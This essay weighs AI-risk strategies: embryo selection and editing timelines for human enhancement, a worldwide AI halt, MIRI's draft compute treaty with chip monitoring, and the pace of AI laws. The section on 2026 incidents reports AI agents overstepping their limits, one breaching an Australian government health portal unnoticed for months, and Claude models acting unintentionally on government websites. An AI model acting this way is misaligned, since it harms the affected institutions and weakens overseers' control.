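Whether enhancement could arrive in time depends heavily on how large an improvement the plan needs. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Benson-Tilsen, the advocate of reprogenetics, wants many people whose cognitive abilities are seven standard deviations above average. That is 105 points above average on an IQ scale, a level chance alone would produce about once in a trillion births. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he thinks alignment is too hard for people now alive to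 solve in time. In *New cause area*, a 2026 forum post, he says he is not a trained biologist and offers to pay experts to criticise his technical case.

### What embryo selection can do now

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can already choose among their embryos. They can test them for single-gene diseases such as sickle cell disease, or use a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. According to Benson-Tilsen's *Overview*, existing scores explain more than 12% of the variation in IQ.

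That doesn't help much when a couple has only a few embryos. Siblings differ less than strangers do, so a score of this quality would typically separate one couple's embryos by only about 4 IQ points. The highest-scoring of ten would have an expected IQ 5 or 6 points above their average. The real gain would probably be smaller, because scores predict differences within families less well and the chosen embryo might not implant.

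Stronger methods would select repeatedly. One proposal, iterated meiotic selection, would put cells through several rounds of meiosis, the division that shuffles chromosomes to make eggs and sperm, and keep the best cells each time. Others would select individual chromosomes or edit stem cells in several rounds. Benson-Tilsen calculates that selection that raised the score by ten standard deviations would raise expected IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. He guesses that iterated selection could do this for about $100,000 in a few months, once someone learns to induce meiosis in cells that keep growing in a dish.

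Fifty points would be an enormous change, but it is less than half of his target. With average parents, the typical child would reach a level that about one person in 2,000 reaches today. Better scores or unusually able parents would raise that level, and some children in a large group would far exceed the average. The calculation also assumes that the effects of variants still add up in a child who has far more favourable variants than anyone alive. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* called that assumption a grave error and pointed out that measuring the side effects takes decades.

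### The remaining laboratory steps

Benson-Tilsen thinks the hardest remaining step is to give the engineered cell the right *epigenetic* state. Epigenetic marks are chemical changes to DNA and the proteins around it that help determine which genes are active. Eggs and sperm carry distinctive patterns of these marks. A cell with an excellent genome but the wrong marks may not develop into a healthy child. Biologists don't fully understand which state is needed or how to produce it.

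The most developed approach copies nature by growing eggs or sperm from stem cells, a process called in vitro gametogenesis (IVG). Katsuhiko Hayashi's team did this with mouse skin cells in 2016, and the resulting eggs produced healthy, fertile pups. Progress with human cells has been much slower. In July 2026, the company Conception announced the first early human egg cells grown from stem cells, in a statement reprinted in *Conception Grows First Early Human Eggs From Stem Cells* (Langtree, 2026). Conception's scientists turned blood cells into stem cells and grew those into miniature ovaries, where the future eggs entered meiosis and formed follicles, the structures that each hold an egg.

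These eggs are not mature. Conception must still grow the follicles to the stage at which an IVF doctor would collect eggs, which it has done with donated human tissue. It must then do safety work, including animal studies. In 2023, Hayashi predicted that researchers would have a lab-grown human egg ready for a fertilisation attempt within five to ten years, or between 2028 and 2033 (Michigan Public, 2023). Conception's result is consistent with that forecast.

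A lab-made egg that can be fertilised could still carry abnormal epigenetic marks. *Genetic and Epigenetic Risks of Male Infertility in ART*, a 2025 review, reports that lab-made eggs and sperm show such marks at imprinted genes, where normally only the mother's or the father's copy is active. Some IVG methods have also produced animals with shorter lives, according to *In Vitro Gamete Production in Mammals*, another 2025 review. Problems like that take a lifetime to detect or rule out.

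### What the 2026 embryo-editing experiments showed

The experiments on editing human embryos that made headlines in 2026 were a real advance, but they don't show that reprogenetics is close, because they dealt with a different problem.

The older editing tool, CRISPR–Cas9, cuts both strands of DNA, and early human embryos repair such cuts badly. Earlier studies found chromosome errors in up to half of all cells after Cas9 editing. Base editors change one DNA letter and nick only one strand. In a June 2026 preprint, *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*, Jerabek, Kim and colleagues used base editors on a cholesterol gene, PCSK9, and on two genes involved in making haemoglobin.

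When the team injected the editor as a protein, 61% of the 77 cells sequenced had the intended PCSK9 change in both copies of the gene, 23% had it in one copy and 16% had it in neither. About a third of embryos treated this way reached the later stages of their first week. When it instead injected RNA instructions for making the editor, all 19 embryos stopped developing early. The team found no large deletions in the base-edited cells, and the targeted chromosomes stayed intact.

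The researchers also checked nine embryos for mosaicism, in which cells of the same embryo have different edits, and found it in seven. This matters in a clinic because a biopsy takes cells from the future placenta, which may not match the cells that become the child. Accuracy depended heavily on the guide molecule that directs the editor to its target. The haemoglobin guide caused changes at 11 of 14 suspected wrong sites, and at the worst site about 37% of the DNA readings showed an edit. The PCSK9 guide had one detectable wrong site, with an editing rate below 1%.

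The results looked less clean by the time *Nature* published the study in September. Large deletions did occur, though far less often than with CRISPR, according to Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos*. The published title, listed in AZoLifeSciences' *Human Embryos Repair Single-Strand DNA Damage Reliably but Fail at Double-Strand Breaks* (2026), no longer includes "without chromosomal alterations". In some experiments every cell had the intended edit, but Dieter Egli, who led the study, said that it is not currently possible to edit embryos safely for patients.

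A separate British-led team got encouraging safety results with a similar tool. In *Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis*, Bower, Orsi and colleagues (2026) disabled a gene that embryos need to form the cells that become the body. They found no lost chromosome material in 23 biopsies, and very few edits at the ten unintended sites they tested. But only 37% of 46 biopsies had the change in both copies of the gene, while another 48% had it in one copy or in only some cells.

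Neither team tried to make a child or edit genes for intelligence. *Highly efficient and precise base editing in discarded human tripronuclear embryos* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) had already reported base editing in human embryos, using ones that could not have developed normally. The biggest gap between this work and enhancement is the number of edits. Intelligence depends on a very large number of genetic variants with tiny effects, so enhancement would require changing many of them. Even if each edit worked 99% of the time, the chance of getting 100 edits right in a single cell would be only 37%.

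Editing stem cells instead of embryos would avoid much of this. A laboratory could edit a dish of cells, find one without errors, grow more from it and repeat. Mosaicism would matter much less, because every later cell would descend from the one that passed the check. But the laboratory would then face the epigenetic problem of turning that cell into a healthy egg or sperm, which better base editors don't solve.

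### Approval, birth and growing up

Safety tests, approval and first use come after the laboratory work. Jerabek and colleagues note that even their edits would not qualify for reproductive use under the latest US National Academies of Sciences guidance, which would allow only natural, common variants. Benson-Tilsen expects the legal obstacles to be manageable once the component technologies prove safe, partly because parents who want healthy children would use nearly the same technology. He puts public support at very roughly 45% for preventing disease and 30% for raising intelligence, so approval for one might not bring approval for the other.

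The children then have to grow up, which Benson-Tilsen allows 15 to 20 years for. A commenter on *New cause area* estimated that it would take 20 to 25 years before an enhanced child could be an active researcher, which seems more realistic for anyone who has to master a technical field before improving on it.

Suppose researchers fertilise the first lab-grown human egg in 2030, near the middle of Hayashi's range, and safety work, approval and combining IVG with strong selection take only five more years, which is optimistic. The first children would be born in about 2036 and turn 20 in 2056, roughly 30 years from now. Benson-Tilsen's *Methods for strong human germline engineering* describes its technical routes only as plausibly feasible within two decades. If they took the full two decades, the first cohort would reach 20 in the mid-2060s.

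A handful of brilliant 20-year-olds might not be enough, either. Benson-Tilsen thinks wisdom, persistence and philosophical insight are probably harder to enhance than intelligence, so people who also have those qualities would have to arise by chance. That would require many enhanced children, and producing them would take even longer if regulators wanted to watch the first ones grow up before allowing wide use.

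### Why methods for adults aren't clearly faster

An adult who became much more intelligent could start work almost at once. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this makes adult methods attractive in principle, and says he would probably join a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project if one existed. Without one, he expects adult enhancement to take decades too.

**Gene editing** would insert favourable variants into the cells of an adult brain. Getting the editor into enough cells is difficult, and the editing damages some DNA. Many of the relevant genes also have their effect before adulthood, and the brain has passed through learning periods that may not reopen. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic estimate of the maximum gain in intelligence is two or three standard deviations.

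The more basic problem with **brain–computer interfaces** is that nobody knows what the computer should compute to make a person better at hard thinking. He is more interested in using electrodes to connect distant parts of one brain, or two people's brains, because neurons may learn on their own how to use the new links. He estimates that a major effect within one brain would take more than a million connections. Current implants provide fewer than 10,000, and electrodes kill more neurons than they record from. Each tenfold increase in connections might take several years of research.

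**Drugs** are easier to deliver, but he thinks existing ones have little effect on the highest levels of ability. A more ambitious idea is to find signalling molecules that switch on large genetic programmes, perhaps the ones that help children learn easily. He hasn't studied this enough to know whether it makes sense, and the connections that children use may be permanently lost by adulthood.

Feedback is slow for all of these methods. Reprogenetics researchers can learn from the genomes and test scores of people already alive, but no such dataset exists for brain implants or experimental drugs. A researcher might treat one volunteer and wait a year for a single result. The volunteer might score higher just from having practised the test, or might need years to develop the new ways of thinking that the treatment made possible. Animal tests can help check safety, but nobody has a measure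 of animal intelligence that carries over well to humans. Commercial demand is low, so there may also be too little money to run many experiments in parallel.

Benson-Tilsen says he could easily be wrong about this, and the argument is weaker than the one about childhood. Progress will probably take decades because experiments are slow, but a lucky early success is still possible.

### Which stages could AI shorten?

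AI could help most with the laboratory work. Conception already uses deep learning to compare its cells with a large atlas of data from human ovaries. Researchers could use better models to choose which signals to add, or to design more accurate gene editors. This would reduce the number of failed experiments, but they would still have to grow the cells and check the results.

AI can probably do less to speed up safety testing. It might predict which eggs carry dangerous marks, but regulators would want evidence from living animals, which take time to grow and age. AI cannot shorten the time children take to grow up at all. If AI finished every laboratory step in 2027 and governments approved the result that year, the first children would still be only about 14 in 2042. Methods for enhancing adults don't have this fixed wait, so AI could speed them up more.

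Any plan that counts on this help has another problem, because AI that could compress decades of biology into a year or two might be close to the superhuman AI that the plan is meant to precede. The commenter on *New cause area* proposed making AI safe first and then using it to develop enhancement, but by then the original reason for enhancement would be gone.

### What is a late rescue worth?

Benson-Tilsen accepts much of the objection about time. He writes in the *FAQ* that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years. He hopes that a credible plan for enhancement would weaken the case for building AGI, which could happen before any child was born, but he doesn't expect the effect to be large. A halt to AGI development could also provide the missing years. His main reply, though, is that AGI might take a long time even without a halt.

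Suppose AGI has the same chance h of arriving in each year, given that it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it is still absent after n years is (1 − h)ⁿ. If enhanced people would make the world safe in year 50, and extra work now brings that forward to year 40, the gain is the chance that AGI arrives between those dates:

(1 − h)⁴⁰ − (1 − h)⁵⁰

If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, it is more likely than not to arrive within seven years. But a rescue that comes after 40 years instead of 50 still cuts the risk by 0.9⁴⁰ − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 1 percentage point. If the yearly chance is 5%, it cuts the risk by about 5 points.

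People who expect AGI almost immediately would put more of the risk in the next few years than a constant yearly chance does. If the yearly chance is 50% for three years and 5% after that, the gain is 0.5³ × (0.95³⁷ − 0.95⁴⁷), or about 0.75 percentage points. The table adds two harsher cases.

| Yearly chance that AGI arrives | Arrives within 15 years | Still absent after 40 years | Gain from a rescue in year 40 instead of 50 |
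|---|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 54% | 12.9% | 5.2 points |
| 10% throughout | 79% | 1.5% | 1.0 point |
| 50% for three years, then 5% | 93% | 1.9% | 0.75 points |
| 50% for three years, then 10% | 96% | 0.25% | 0.17 points |
| 20% throughout | 96% | 0.01% | 0.01 points |

The reply holds up surprisingly well in the third case. Someone who gives AGI an 87.5% chance of arriving within three years can still have nearly as much reason to speed up enhancement as someone who gives it a 10% chance each year, because the gain from doing so depends on the small chance of a very long wait. In both of the last two rows, AGI has a 96% chance of arriving within 15 years, but the gain is about 14 times larger in one than in the other.

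The reply depends on whether the yearly chance of AGI would fall if the next few years passed without it. It might, because that would be evidence that current methods lack something important, which could take decades to find. But someone who is confident that AGI will arrive by 2050, whether or not current methods are enough, should put the gain at practically zero.

The calculation is also generous in assuming that the rescue would certainly work and that AGI arriving first would certainly be catastrophic. If there were only a 50% chance that the technology produced people who were able enough, and a 50% chance that those people then solved the problem and persuaded everyone else to act on the solution, the 0.75 points would shrink to about 0.19. Ten years of acceleration is also a lot to expect, especially from one donor or one laboratory.

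On the other hand, the dates in the example may be too late. If the first cohort were ready in year 30 instead of year 40, as the optimistic schedule above would allow, the gain would be 2.8 points with a constant 10% yearly chance and 1.3 points in the third case. Even a gain of 0.19 points in the chance of avoiding human extinction would save about 15 million lives in expectation in a population of eight billion, not counting future generations.

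By the same arithmetic, adult methods deserve more weight than Benson-Tilsen gives them. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, there is a 21% chance that it will not have arrived after 15 years, and only a 4% chance after 30. An adult method ready in 15 years could therefore be worth as much as reprogenetics ready in 30, even if it were only a fifth as likely to work. This assumes that adult treatment would raise intelligence enough to matter, but he puts the ceiling for gene editing at two or three standard deviations, well short of the seven he thinks the problem requires.

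## Does winning a halt take years, or could it happen in months?

Winning a worldwide halt would probably take years in the usual way, but frightened governments have sometimes reached agreements within months. Most of those years would be spent persuading leaders to want a halt, and leaders could change their minds quickly. Enhancement can't be sped up in the same way, because the enhanced children would still need years to grow up.

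Whether a halt needs a long timeline depends on how long it takes to win, not on how much time it then provides. Campaigners might spend ten years on a treaty that holds for decades, or a company might decide within weeks on a delay that gains a few days.

### The slow route

On the slow route, campaigners persuade the public and legislators, then seek national laws, then an international agreement with a way to check compliance.

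ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, has tried the first step in Canada. Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, describes giving more than 200 briefings since July 2025 and personally briefing over 135 of the country's roughly 430 members of parliament and senators. More than 40 parliamentarians now publicly support ControlAI's statement. That is impressive for what Ishual calls a "one-man army", but it is only about a tenth of parliament, and Canada doesn't build the most advanced AI.

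The later steps have gone more slowly. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contained draft text for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, but three years later no such treaty exists. In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Most of the other pending AI safety bills would not even slow development, according to *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026).

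### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft treaty is the most detailed plan for the last step. Scher and colleagues would ban anyone from training a new model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, slightly less than some near-frontier models used in 2025. Training runs above 10²² operations would need approval. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, and either could block a decision. Several of the draft's fifteen articles set time limits:

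| Article | What would happen | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| III | The head of the technical body changes a limit in an emergency, without waiting for the council | The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it |
| V | Each country finds all its large groups of AI chips and puts them in monitored sites | 120 days after the agreement takes effect |
| X | A country lets inspectors into a suspected site | 24 hours after the council calls for an inspection |
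| XI | A country answers another's concern about a possible violation | 36 hours to acknowledge it, 5 days to explain |
| XIV | The council holds a review conference | After 3 years, and every 3 years after that |
| XV | A country that wants to leave gives notice, and gives up its large groups of chips | 12 months |

Article V covers any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Most AI chips are in a small number of very large data centres, so inspectors could start with those. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues plan to monitor sites with more than the equivalent of 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They allow two years for the smallest groups, which is hard to reconcile with the 120 days in Article V. The longer period seems more realistic, since they expect groups of fewer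 than 100 chips to be difficult to find.

Governments could start a halt before better verification technology is ready. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop chips that can reliably report how people are using them. Until then, inspectors would work inside the data centres, and operators would switch off any chips whose use the inspectors couldn't verify.

These periods all start when the agreement takes effect, but the draft has no article on how or when that happens. Scher and colleagues outline six stages, without dates. The first three cover joint declarations, secure communication channels, exchanges of data and then negotiations, and the treaty comes in the fourth. They wrote in 2025 that the political will for the treaty did not yet exist, but they expected leaders to act if they understood the danger.

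Delay would also make the treaty harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. If research continued at that pace for two years, inspectors would have to look for groups of chips about a ninth as large. The draft also assumes that governments act before anyone has trained an AI that can greatly speed up AI research. After that, they would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which would require much more intrusive monitoring. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the world may already have passed this point.

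### How long past treaties took

Nuclear treaties are the obvious comparison, because rival powers had to limit something they valued and check that the other side did the same.

| Treaty | Starting point | Signed | In force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Irish proposal, 1958 | 1968 | 1970 | 12 years |
| START I, which cut long-range nuclear weapons | First talks, 1982 | 1991 | 1994 | 12 years |
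| SALT I, which froze numbers of missile launchers | First talks, 1969 | 1972 | 1972 | 3 years |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | First talks, 1958 | 1963 | 1963 | 5 years |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | Chernobyl accident, April 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 | 6 months |

The five-year figure for the Partial Test Ban Treaty is misleading because negotiators spent most of that time failing to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests. Then the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. In July 1963, negotiators in Moscow finished a treaty in less than two weeks, and it came into force that October, a year after the crisis. They moved so fast partly because they left out underground tests, which were hard to detect and which both countries continued for decades.

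The convention that followed Chernobyl was even faster. Its drafters had a head start because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on the same subject the year before. The convention also required very little of governments, which only had to tell their neighbours about an accident that might spread radiation across a border.

A halt to frontier AI would require far more than that, because it would stop some of the world's most valuable companies from building their main product and would need more inspection than the test ban did. The two fast cases show that governments can complete the formal steps within months, but they are exceptions, and in both a disaster or near-disaster had already changed leaders' minds.

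### Three quicker routes

Jurkovic wants a pause or aggressive *pacing* within 6 to 12 months because he thinks superintelligence might arrive around early 2028 if nobody slows development. Pacing means slowing frontier development without stopping it. He proposes three ways to meet the 6-to-12-month deadline.

The first is to persuade the AI companies directly, which could be the quickest because it needs no legislation. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes how a single company might begin. It would announce that it had stopped trying to make its models more capable, move the staff doing that work to alignment and products, and start training again if its rivals did not follow. It could define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, without waiting for an industry-wide definition. Irving argues that a deal to pause only under certain conditions isn't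 necessarily easier to get, because each company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about the others.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. When some of his staff asked whether Anthropic should stop training better models even if competitors carried on, he dismissed the idea, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

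The second route is through California, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have their headquarters. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger AI safety rules. Two months later, the resulting report recommended giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to start work on this with the legislature in January.

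Bills in California, though, usually take effect the following January (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*), so a law passed in 2027 would normally start in January 2028. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher before then. The state could act sooner with a two-thirds vote, a budget measure, an executive order or emergency powers. But in 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required companies to be able to shut down their most powerful models, and the US Justice Department has a task force that targets California's AI laws.

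Jurkovic's third route is to lobby Congress or the Trump administration if, within six months, there is an incident about ten times as severe as an earlier one involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Congress can move quickly after a shock. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and President Trump signed the CARES Act, a $2 trillion relief package, two weeks after he declared COVID-19 a national emergency. ethanelasky cites these two laws as models and wants campaigners to have an ambitious bill ready for a similar moment.

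### What happened in 2026

Many AI incidents came to light in 2026, but none led to a halt. *Fortune* reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving. In one, according to *Information Age*, an agent breached an Australian government health-insurance portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September. Anthropic disclosed in October that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies.

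According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*, public attention to AI risk surged in September after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. It's hard to know how much of the surge came from the incidents rather than from Coxon's warning. Politics was shifting too. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, started with more than $100 million but received no new donations in the third quarter. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that funds favouring AI safety had by then become a major force in the midterm elections.

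The companies changed their public position quickly. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. In September, Amodei called for companies to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day (Parekh, *'All Together Now' in AI*, 2026).

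Their actions were more modest. At the end of November, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted better alignment and stronger protection against theft of the model, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also began experimenting with a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

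The US government also showed it could act quickly. In June, it forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models for about 20 days. But this kept customers from using models that Anthropic had already trained, which is much easier than stopping several companies from training new ones.

Diplomacy also moved faster than the nuclear precedents would suggest, though it produced few firm commitments. After President Trump's September summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, *Axios* reported. The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account said that AI should always remain under human control. The US Treasury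 secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that none of the written statements mentioned this agreement.

The incident channel resembles a measure from the second stage of MIRI's sequence, but the first stage is still incomplete. That stage calls for a formal joint declaration with specific commitments. Neither government has publicly begun negotiating limits on training, which would come in the third stage.

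### How much time did the first steps gain?

The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's research continued during those weeks, so the company could improve its methods while it waited to use them.

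Waiting periods do more, because they apply to each new model and keep it out of the research that produces the next one. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if kept in place throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and top-expert-dominating AI by about four. Amodei has proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the estimates for the longer wait rest on the generous assumption that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

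Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland may both be right, because a delay can erase much of one company's lead while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives.

All of these gains are far shorter than the 12 years START I took. But 3.5 months is longer than it took in 1963 to go from the opening of the Moscow talks to a treaty in force. If leaders already wanted a halt, pacing could give them time to arrange one.

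Lifland would go further and reverse the usual order by having the United States pause AI research before it negotiates. He wants the pause to start as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then wants it to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown might also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies learn from American models and may steal American methods.

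### Would a hurried halt hold?

A hurried halt may be brief, limited to one country or badly enforced. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects the US government to try to slow AI in the near future, perhaps because harmful incidents keep happening. He warns that if nobody has worked out how to do it, policymakers will adopt a flawed version. He also thinks that stopping and then having to restart from a worse position would be a blunder.

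A halt by the United States alone would be fragile. Scher and colleagues estimate that it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China agreed to halt but did not enforce the agreement elsewhere, it might last a couple of years before another country reached the frontier.

The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 shows that a halt can happen in months. In August of that year, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests if the Soviet Union did the same. Less than three months later, by early November, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped, without a treaty or inspections. The pause lasted almost three years, although France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in 1960. It ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the following month the Soviets exploded the largest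 bomb in history.

### Does a halt belong among the slow bets?

Halt advocacy is a slow bet only if it relies on a decade of persuasion and diplomacy. A company, a state or a frightened government could act within a year, and may become more likely to as the danger becomes more visible. The statistician Nate Silver, quoted by Hashim and colleagues, predicted with medium confidence that a single major AI disruption to a system such as banking or aviation would change opinion very rapidly. Such a disruption may be more likely if timelines are short, because AI would be improving quickly and companies would be giving it more to do. If AI improved slowly and caused little trouble, a halt could be harder to win even with decades to campaign.

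If a halt could be won in months, the bets would be less correlated. None of the three strong bets from earlier could work in a short-timeline world. Suppose one of them is instead a halt with a 20% chance of success in that world. The chance that at least one bet succeeds then rises from 49.6% to 59.6%, whereas adding a fourth slow bet would have raised it only to 49.9%. The correlation between the halt and either of the other bets falls from 0.67 to 0.49, and it would disappear if a halt were equally likely in both kinds of world.

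The 20% is only an illustration, and the events of 2026 suggest it could be too high. A year of incidents and growing alarm led to promises, talks and a few days or weeks of expected delay. A more serious warning might also come too late. Paul Christiano, quoted by Hashim and colleagues, gives about a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. An incident would have to frighten governments into acting and still leave them enough time. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, argues that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning.

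Suppose, too, that half of all hurried halts collapsed before they did any good. The halt's chance in a short-timeline world would drop to 10% and the joint figure to 54.6%, still five points higher than without a halt. Preparation could improve those odds. Scher and colleagues recommend several steps before any treaty exists, including locating the world's AI chips and funding trial verification projects. A government that had done both could enforce a sudden decision to stop.

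## How long do laws and institutions take to matter?

An ambitious AI law can take more than seven years to go from formal proposal to full effect, and a modest one about a year. Executive action can be much faster. In June 2026, the US government cut off access to two of Anthropic's models in one evening. But officials relied on a 2018 law and a type of letter they already used for computer chips, so the quick decision depended on slow work finished years before.

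### Seven years for the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to how risky their uses are and has separate rules for general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT series. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The member states took until December 2022 to agree on a negotiating position, and the European Parliament took until June 2023 to agree on its own, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024). Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

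Companies had few duties on that day, because different parts of the Act apply from different dates. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the schedule:

- **February 2025:** bans on certain uses of AI.
- **August 2025:** rules for general-purpose models, but without fines for their makers.
- **August 2026:** most of the remaining rules, and the start of enforcement.
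- **December 2027:** rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or policing.
- **August 2028:** rules for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices.

The rules for stand-alone systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. They set general requirements, and technical standards are supposed to tell companies how to meet them. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for those standards in May 2023, before the Act was final. The bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August. They published the first standard in October 2026, nearly three and a half years after the request.

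In November 2025, with the standards still missing, the Commission proposed postponing the deadline. Lawmakers split the proposal off from a larger package and fast-tracked it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. So the EU can legislate in eight months, at least when it is giving companies more time. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time.

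The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are the ones that matter most for superhuman AI, and their dates were not postponed. They also took less time than the rest of the Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on such models, and the member states and Parliament added one during the negotiations. The rules took about 20 months from the December 2023 deal to apply and 32 to become enforceable.

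Even that was slightly too slow for the first serious test, Anthropic's Mythos model, which alarmed officials in Washington and Brussels when the company unveiled it in April 2026. The European Commission got access through an agreement with Anthropic, which the Commission confirmed on 1 June, two months before its enforcement powers began. It can now ask a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and fine the company if it refuses. But these powers cover models on the European market, so they would do little about a system that an American company used only for its own research.

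### California and New York asked for less

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. Its successor, SB 53, was introduced on 7 January 2025 and passed on 13 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, just under a year after its introduction.

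That speed owed a lot to the earlier failure. Legislators had already argued over a stricter version, and SB 53 built on a June 2025 report from a state working group, as Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) explains. SB 53 was also much weaker. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists its main duties, which are to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share assessments of catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals would also have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for some AI, neither of which SB 53 requires.

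The New York legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet signed it when Newsom signed SB 53. She signed the RAISE Act in December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, about 22 months after lawmakers introduced it.

### What the US government did in June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework for AI companies. Under the framework, companies could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

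The agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August, roughly on time, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. But the administration did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.

The second action came ten days after the order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no easy way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody.

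In late June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government then relaxed the controls further and that Fable was back by 1 July. Anthropic said it would let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release. The voluntary framework had become harder to refuse. A congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, whether the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal", according to S&P Global (2026).

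| Measure | Formal start | Takes effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk AI in products | April 2021 | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models, with fines | April 2021 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
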